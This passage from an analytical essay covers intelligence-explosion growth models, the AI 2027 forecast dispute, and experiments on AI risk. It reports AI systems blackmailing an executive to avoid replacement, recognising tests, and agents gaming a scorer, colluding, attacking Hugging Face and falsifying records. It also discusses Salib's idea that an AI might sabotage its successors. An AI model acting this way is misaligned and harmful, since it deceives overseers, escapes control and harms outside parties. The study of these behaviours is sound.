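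When *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can be explosive only if *φ* exceeds 1. But then a constant team of human researchers would be enough to cause explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When *σ* equals 1, adding labour can raise research effort without limit, but only in proportion to labour's weight. Whether the compute objection succeeds therefore depends largely on whether *σ* is below or above 1.

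### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Nobody can observe *σ* directly, but laboratories' spending may reveal it. If a laboratory buys its inputs as cheaply as it can, the ratio of compute to staff should follow

*ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant*,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With a *σ* of 2.58, the laboratory would use about six times as much compute per employee, but with a *σ* of 0.5 it would use only 41 per cent more.

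Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58 from 27 firm-years of data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. By this estimate, limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

They then tried a second specification. As the leading AI systems get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

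*E = x × research compute / training compute*.

Training compute is the compute the laboratory uses to train its leading systems. The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller experiments, so if an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. The estimate of the elasticity *σ* was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

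The two estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages double, and a frontier training run comes to need 100 times as much compute. A frontier-sized experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the laboratory also moves some of its budget from staff to compute. In the first specification, which uses the price of compute, the laboratory is spending a larger share on the input that became cheaper, as firms do when that input can replace the other. The second uses the price of a frontier experiment, so the same shift is towards the input that became more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it.

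Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first uses better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of *σ*, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and their estimate of how laboratories trade experiments against staff depends entirely on changes in staff. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

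If the true ratio were constant but different from a third, neither estimate of *σ* would change. But the ratio is too poorly known to assume it was constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, which would make the ratio nine rather than a third.

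Whitfill and Wu also acknowledge that their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, that many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and that they had to guess which chips each laboratory used. They add that causes can run in both directions, for instance if researchers who get more out of compute both earn higher wages and use more compute. They partly corrected for this, and the results stayed much the same.

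They also varied the sample and the way they calculated prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. In the second specification, *σ* stayed close to zero or fell below it. In the first, it was 2.30 for DeepMind alone, 1.49 for the years from 2020, and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. By the conditions above, a value below 1 would rule out an explosion, but the 0.89 estimate is too uncertain to exclude values slightly above 1.

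In practice, a *σ* of 0.89 is also very different from 0.5. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour would still multiply research effort by about seven, and the ceiling would be more than 300 times the original effort. Progress could therefore speed up enormously before compute stopped the acceleration. To judge whether growth can accelerate for ever, one needs to know whether *σ* is above or below 1, but a government preparing for the next few years also needs to know how far away the ceiling is.

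The ceiling can also move. In the second specification, Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, which assumes that artificial researchers are no better than people at learning from small experiments. If they could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. Supporters of the explosion argument expect this, so a model with a fixed *x* leaves out part of their reply. If *x* does rise, treating it as fixed is a structural error that more of the same data would not correct.

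### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, since improvements may get harder to find or some other input may run short. Two of the paper's nine authors, Whitfill and Wu, had earlier studied compute and labour, and the paper describes their findings as inconclusive.

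The paper examines whether progress in AI could become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In the central loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms further. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

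Limits on several inputs can weaken the loop. Some research tasks may still need people, and good data may run out. Running experiments, running the artificial researchers and training new systems all need compute. Even a loop that is strong enough today to accelerate progress may do so only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI system, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient.

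Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This could happen because algorithms can be easy to check automatically, while much valuable work isn't. Such an acceleration would be an explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition, which concerns only the quality of algorithms, but it might have little effect on the wider economy.

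They then put rough numbers on the central loop, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They assume that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, with both tripling each year. On these figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

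Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that the company's AI system, Claude, made them about four times as productive. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all, and Anthropic's best system has since gained 16 points on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and note that engineers' productivity tends to increase more than research does, because research also depends on other inputs.

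This calculation shows which numbers matter, but small changes to them reverse its conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the fastest, tenfold a year instead of threefold, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. The return of 9 per cent a point is also an average, and they think the return has been rising. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent return would be 19 per cent a point. Other corrections make an explosion less likely. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has therefore grown faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

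The paper also has equations for an economic loop, in which better AI brings in money that buys more compute and data. The calibration leaves this loop out, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic effects would be slower. This matters a great deal to someone asking whether AI progress will accelerate for any reason, though not for a software-only explosion, which by definition gets no extra hardware. The equations also leave out politics, although Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

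### More tasks or cheaper labour

The models so far add up research labour as if all of it were alike. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT systems.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. AI improves in capability when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and in efficiency when the same compute produces more output on tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

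If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit research. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, when people have to do half of the tasks, research can never exceed about six times what they could do without AI, however efficient the AI becomes. When they have to do a tenth, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of artificial labour over more and more tasks.

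Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance, divided by the rate at which research staff has grown. The estimates are about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, which give a ratio of 1.07 when converted to continuous growth rates.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that a system can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates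 about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, and the ratio for capability is 3.45.

This ratio is well above 1 and would still be about 2.3 if he had used METR's slower trend since 2019 instead of its faster one since 2023. The assumption about task length is less secure. Deciding which line of research to abandon might take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system that can complete day-long programming tasks. If the hardest tasks to automate are short, progress on long tasks is weak evidence of progress on the hardest ones.

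To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the sets. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on his ranges and on the model being right. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the sets, which is a more robust result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in the outcome, more than learning everything else would.

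Compute in Tadepalli's model only runs artificial researchers. The model doesn't include compute for experiments, as he says. It also leaves out training compute, the full automation of research, and AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to work on. The 49 per cent figure therefore can't be used to answer the objection that experiments will run short. If research also needed a fixed supply of experiments that labour could not replace, research effort would be capped, and growth in his model would slow down even if both ratios were far above 1.

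His use of the symbol *σ* can hide this. His *σ* describes how easily one research task can replace another, and he sets it at 0.61. That value would practically rule out an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, but there the scarce input is a fixed amount of compute for experiments. In his model it is human work, and AI takes over more of that work as it improves.

| Possible constraint | Whitfill and Wu | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
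|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Included | Included | Left out |
| Tasks that only people can do | Left out | Included | Included |
| Compute to run artificial researchers | Included | Included | Included |
| Data | Left out | In the model but not the calibration | Left out |
| Money for more hardware | Left out | In the model but not the calibration | Left out |

### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

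Researchers use these models to study whether AI progress would accelerate if AI did the research. Forecasters also want to know when that might start. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes superintelligence arriving in 2027 through self-improvement. It came with a model for estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder".

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which argues that the structure of this model lacks adequate support. Much of the critique concerns the model's curve for time horizon growth. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes equally long, but the model gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. titotal argues that most of the objections also apply to an updated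 version of the model released that month.

An example shows how much the shape of the curve can decide. Suppose the next doubling takes five months, and compare constant doublings with doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the one before:

| Doublings still needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
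| 30 | 150 months | 48 months |
| Any number | no limit | less than 50 months |

Ten doublings multiply the time horizon by about 1,000. Someone who overestimated today's horizon by that factor might think 20 doublings remained when 30 did. Their forecast would be wrong by 50 months on the first curve but only about four on the second. A forecast of when AI will reach some higher level should depend on its present ability. If it barely does, the forecaster has mostly assumed the answer by choosing the curve. Progress may well accelerate, possibly because of the feedback loops in this section, but a curve that assumes acceleration provides no evidence for it.

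*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the original model had "important limitations and a few outright errors", but disagrees with most of the criticism. It reports that fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in one version of the model, using Lifland's values. It defends publishing the model by arguing that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It compares the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help people prepare without predicting what will happen.

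*The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but still argues that imperfect models are useful. Its author had already found superexponential growth suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code, but had missed many of the other problems. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* reports that Kokotajlo had moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication.

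The forecasters are right that publishing a model exposes its assumptions. Critics could find these errors because they had the code, and they couldn't have done the same with an unstated hunch. But a model can be better than a hunch and still be inadequate for choosing a date. Corrections that move the median by 27 months matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to finish a degree, but little to someone who only wants to know whether very capable AI could arrive within a decade.

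### Whether an AI would want a better successor

All these growth models assume that artificial researchers work on improving AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI system able to improve AI might have good reason not to. People fear a more capable AI because its goals could conflict with theirs, and a more capable successor could threaten an existing AI system for the same reason.

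Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it ends up valuing the bending of metal because that is how it earned its rewards. If it trained a better successor on the same task, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would compete with the first system for metal. Giving both systems the same official objective doesn't prevent this conflict, because the first system's real goal differs from that objective.

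Even an exact copy of an AI might have goals that conflict with the original's. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy wants the metal for its own bending. Faster hardware looks like a safer way for the AI to improve itself, but building it would take many physical steps that people might notice, and Salib thinks that running much faster could itself change what the AI wants.

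An AI would hesitate to improve itself only if it understood the danger and could not prevent it, so the order in which it acquires abilities matters. Salib argues that it will probably learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and last to ensure that a successor shares its goals. His reasons are that most people can grasp the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the intended goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

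The growth equations can represent reluctance by having artificial researchers devote only a share *s* of their effort to improving AI. If *s* is constant, even at 1 per cent, there is less artificial research labour at any moment, but it still grows in proportion to *A*. The conditions for explosive growth are therefore unchanged, though an explosion would start later. Preventing one would require *s* to keep falling as AI improved. If *s* fell in proportion to 1/*A*, for example, the amount of artificial research labour would never grow.

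The more serious difficulty is that laboratories now direct this work. OpenAI's decisions led to the hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute used for coding by AI. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These systems help build their successors because people give them the task, so no system had to decide that a successor would serve its own goals.

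Salib partly anticipates this. He accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and he excludes tools that improve AI without understanding their own goals. He also suggests that reluctant AI systems might resist by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. His argument therefore applies to laboratories only if their systems have goals of their own, care about keeping those goals, and can obstruct the work without being noticed and replaced. Such a system would also have to believe that obstruction could work. If people were going to build the successor anyway, the system might do better to help and try to influence the successor's goals.

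## Experiments and tests that stand in for real-world AI risk

Games and growth equations contain no actual AI, but researchers can also use experiments on real AI systems as models. People who study AI risk rely mostly on these kinds:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A score on a virology exam, for example, stands in for the ability to help someone in a laboratory.
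- A staged scenario puts an AI system into an invented situation, and its behaviour there stands in for its behaviour in real use.
- A model organism is an AI system, often a small one, that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. It stands in for a more capable system that might acquire the flaw by accident.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained an AI system to write code with hidden security holes. The system then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This mostly did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The experiment concerns how a narrow lesson spreads to other behaviour, which could also happen in ordinary training, even though developers are unlikely to train a product this way. The same system would be less reliable for testing fixes,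 because a method that removes an implanted flaw might fail on one that developed over months of ordinary training.

### What animal experiments get wrong

The name "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study species such as mice and flies to learn about people. Medical researchers have long known that this can fail. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, in its first trial on people. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large, but all six men became critically ill. The drug acts on a molecule called CD28, and its developers had good reason to think the monkey version was similar enough. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries CD28 in people but not in that species of monkey. The monkeys lacked the process that made the drug dangerous, so their good health was not evidence that it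 was safe for people.

Monkeys resemble people far more closely than mice do, but that overall resemblance did not help. An experiment on an AI system likewise needs to match the real-world situation it stands in for in the features that produce the result, which may include the system's abilities, the skills of the people using it, and the obstacles and opportunities around it. An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that did not arise with the monkeys' immune cells in the drug trial.

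### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Written tests had suggested that language models could greatly help beginners with dangerous biology. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems that people can solve at a desk. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without language models on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

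None of these tests involves hands-on work, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that biologists use as a research tool. About half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

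The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had stated their expectations in advance. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With language models |
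|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial in the bottom row had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect of language models precisely. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without them was 6.6 per cent, the true rate with them could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent. The forecasters expected language models to multiply the success rate by 27 / 12 = 2.25, which lies inside the interval. So the trial showed that the forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but it did not rule out the improvement they predicted. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would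 have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the share of people who completed the step was larger in the language-model group. They then combined the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after they had seen the data, and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but a biosecurity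 official might also consider a 2.5-fold increase large, and the trial can't confidently exclude that.

The trial also left out parts of the real problem. The laboratory was already equipped, participants did not have to obtain any materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The AI systems date from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since.

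### Why the written tests and the trial disagreed

One popular explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, skill people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do a task taught them things that text did not.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants had failed before manual skill mattered. One core task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely at a computer. In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials, and 12 went on to succeed. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made the laboratory work seem like the hard part. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that many had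 requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 of the 60 used materials and a method that could have worked.

Twelve successes out of 56 is 21 per cent, but 12 out of 29 is 41 per cent. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of them might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. But in the conversations, the language models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle.

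Rodriguez and colleagues report that systems from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that future trials could find a larger benefit. Their suggestion again relies on inferring success in the laboratory from the quality of written advice, an inference that disappointed people in 2025. It has a better basis this time because they identified a specific cause of failure and checked whether it remains, but only another trial can show how much difference the improvement in advice makes.

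Benchmarks also usually test an AI system without the person who will use it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a virology test of 322 questions: 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices using language models, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest language models by themselves. The novices had older models, so these figures exaggerate how much worse models do when novices use them. But Zhang and colleagues also found that language models often did better alone than with novices. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer may reject good advice, follow bad advice or ask the wrong question. Unlike a benchmark of what the system knows, the trial measured what beginners could do with it.

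OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. The tasks are based on raw experimental data because earlier benchmarks used charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. This makes the test more realistic, but it does not include novices. It may therefore be adequate for judging whether an AI system could assist a trained scientist, but not whether it could turn a beginner into one.

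### Blackmail in an invented office

Benchmarks test what an AI system can do, while staged scenarios can also test what it tends to do. One of the best-known examples of a staged scenario is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 AI systems from several developers into invented companies, with no real people involved. In one scenario, the system managed a company's email and was told to pursue a certain goal. It read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Other messages revealed that the executive was having an affair.

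Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. In a control version where nobody planned to replace the system and its goal matched the company's, none of the systems blackmailed anyone. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

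In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise this study and others about "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They argue that much of the research repeats the mistakes of people who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s, but they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

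Those researchers got excited about individual stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, on first seeing a swan, made the signs for "water" and "bird". But nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest string of signs was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

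Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of scheming:

- Researchers rely on striking anecdotes without saying how often the behaviour occurs. A famous story has GPT-4 deceiving a human worker into solving an online puzzle for it, but people seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the website where it found the worker.
- Many studies lack a proper control. In one experiment on cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones.
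- Menacing stories can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. An AI system with contradictory instructions about shutting down may waver between them. It might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.
- Researchers use words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments have not established.

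Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail study's scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the system under strong pressure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in a less contrived setting. Anthropic's control version shows that the threat or the conflicting goal contributed to the blackmail, so the behaviour was not random, but it doesn't show what the system would do if it also had a decent alternative. Researchers could test that by adding one, such as a second manager willing to hear an appeal.

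One of the researchers on the blackmail study replied that the team had never claimed to measure ordinary behaviour and had stated prominently that the setting was artificial. He distinguished three reasons for running such experiments. The first is to estimate how likely an AI system is to misbehave, which requires good controls because it is trivially easy to produce almost any behaviour by asking for it. The second is to learn whether a system is capable of a sophisticated act, which one clear case can sometimes show. The third is to search deliberately for failures in order to refute a claim such as "this system always follows its rules", and a single failure does that however strange the situation. He put the blackmail study in the third group.

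This is a good defence of the experiment, but it limits how the numbers can be used. A blackmail rate of 5 per cent would have proved the possibility just as well. If a real system faced a comparable situation, with a threat, a secret and no good alternative, once in every million tasks, a rate of 96 per cent would mean about one blackmail attempt per million tasks. If such situations arose once in every thousand tasks, there would be 960 attempts per million. The experiment does not estimate how often they arise, and that frequency affects the number of attempts much more than whether the rate is 80 or 96 per cent.

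The same researcher rejected the objection to words such as "willing". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves offstage. The researcher answered that users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to describe what that character wants. Both points seem right. A blackmail email does the same damage whether or not the model was playing a part, but to predict whether the model will write another, we need to know which situations lead it to play that part.

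### When an AI system recognises a test

An AI system may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested ("evaluation awareness"). Summerfield and colleagues object to the term because some of the evidence comes from asking systems whether a transcript came from a test, and identifying test transcripts is different from knowing that one is being tested.

However, a test can fail to predict behaviour in real use even when the system being tested has no awareness. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tests were misleading because the cars' behaviour depended on cues that were present only in the laboratory.

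In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Something else may have differed between the runs, so this doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the better behaviour. But suppose that it did, and let *q* be the share of runs in which the system recognises the test. The rate that a tester observes is then

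*6.5 × q + 55.1 × (1 − q)* per cent.

| Share of runs in which the system recognises the test | Observed blackmail rate | Rate when the system thinks the situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| 20.6% | 45.1% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 55.1% |

The system had only become better at recognising tests, but a tester who saw the rate fall from 54 to 11 per cent might conclude that it had become much safer.

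In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that mentions of being evaluated in a system's written reasoning had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training. In the same study, they trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They also found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

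A rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent in how often the system mentioned a test would be too small to explain so large a fall in bad behaviour. Even if the system behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, the rise would remove only about a fifth of the bad behaviour. Either most of the improvement was real, or the system was responding to signs of a test without mentioning them. We can't tell which from its written reasoning, because that may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

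Using a different measure of awareness may not help much. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 openly available AI systems and concludes that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures was statistically significant. A system that rarely mentions tests could therefore still behave differently in them, so a developer who reports low evaluation awareness needs to say which kind.

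Evaluation awareness makes ordinary safety tests less reliable, but it makes AI systems better subjects for studying some arguments about risk. Cold Takes compared experiments on AI to aliens experimenting on mice. Its reason for doubting such experiments was that the systems of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to "play the training game", which means behaving in whatever way earns the most reward from their trainers, including by deceiving them. If a system can't do this, its honesty is no evidence about systems that can, just as monkeys staying healthy was no evidence about a drug that could not act on some of their cells. Systems that can tell tests from real use have at least part of the ability that the earlier systems lacked.

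Cold Takes also described results that would be reassuring. Researchers would first show that a system has some ability, then train it in a way that should reward using that ability, and correctly predict that it would do something else. Many such successes would suggest that they understood how training shapes behaviour well enough to say when a system would not learn to deceive its trainers. A long list of tests in which the system behaved well would be less reassuring, because a system playing the training game would pass them too.

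### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked a real company during a hacking test. The company, Hugging Face, hosts AI systems and data for other developers. Testers usually assume that what an AI system does in a test has no effect outside it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI to find out what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

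*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) summarises METR's findings about agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, though people had previously believed that only one or two were responsible. Most of those that attacked seem to have been looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could get round it. The investigators had expected them to want the test answers. Some agents had also produced false records of their own actions.

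The test's designers in effect relied on a model in which each agent worked alone, could not reach the outside world and left an accurate record. All three assumptions failed, which also affects what anyone can learn from the results. A tester who counts 700 attackers among 1,200 agents can't conclude that a single agent would attack 58 per cent of the time, because one agent may have made a discovery that the others copied. The same dependence between failures misled people who assessed mortgage securities. False records are worse, because testers normally use the records to find out whether anything has gone wrong.

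Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of contrived stories applies less well here, because nobody wrote a story that required the agents to attack an outside company. But the agents were already taking a hacking test, so the incident is weak evidence about how an agent would behave on an ordinary task such as booking a flight. The agents may simply have been trying very hard to get a good score, rather than pursuing secret ambitions. That explanation would count against calling the incident scheming, but not against the argument for extinction from misaligned AI. Premises A1 and A2 of that argument require only that an agent pursues a badly specified goal and disrupts its surroundings to do so.

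The incident is also relevant to the suggestion that extinction by AI might be "invisible to science". Agents acted through other agents, interfered with the means of controlling them and did things their testers had not foreseen. Investigators could therefore observe at least some of the processes that a model of that argument may need to include, in systems that fell far short of threatening humanity. But these processes became visible because a supposedly safe test harmed an outside company, which supports the worry that experiments on more capable systems may be dangerous. The incident also does not show that every restriction will fail, or what would follow if one did.

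Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which a large developer's agents did something their users did not want, got out of a test or made up results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the systems involved and analyse their training data. The researchers could then repeat an incident with one feature changed, such as whether the agents could communicate, and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents would also require the number of runs in which nothing happened, and the count leaves out any incident that nobody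 noticed.

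## Risk probabilities when the model itself may be wrong

People deciding whether to switch on a machine or release an AI system often want a single number for the risk. A model can supply one, but the number holds only if the model and the reasoning around it are right. Tadepalli gave this warning about his figure of 49 per cent for an intelligence explosion. People who quote a figure easily leave out this condition, and when the figure is very small, leaving it out can change the estimated risk a thousandfold.

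### The chance of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Let *X* mean that a catastrophe happens, and let *A* mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of *X* if *A* is true. But the argument is either sound or not, so the full probability is the chance of a catastrophe with a sound argument plus the chance of one with a flawed argument:

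*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the risk would be only one in a thousand. The total is

*10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶*,

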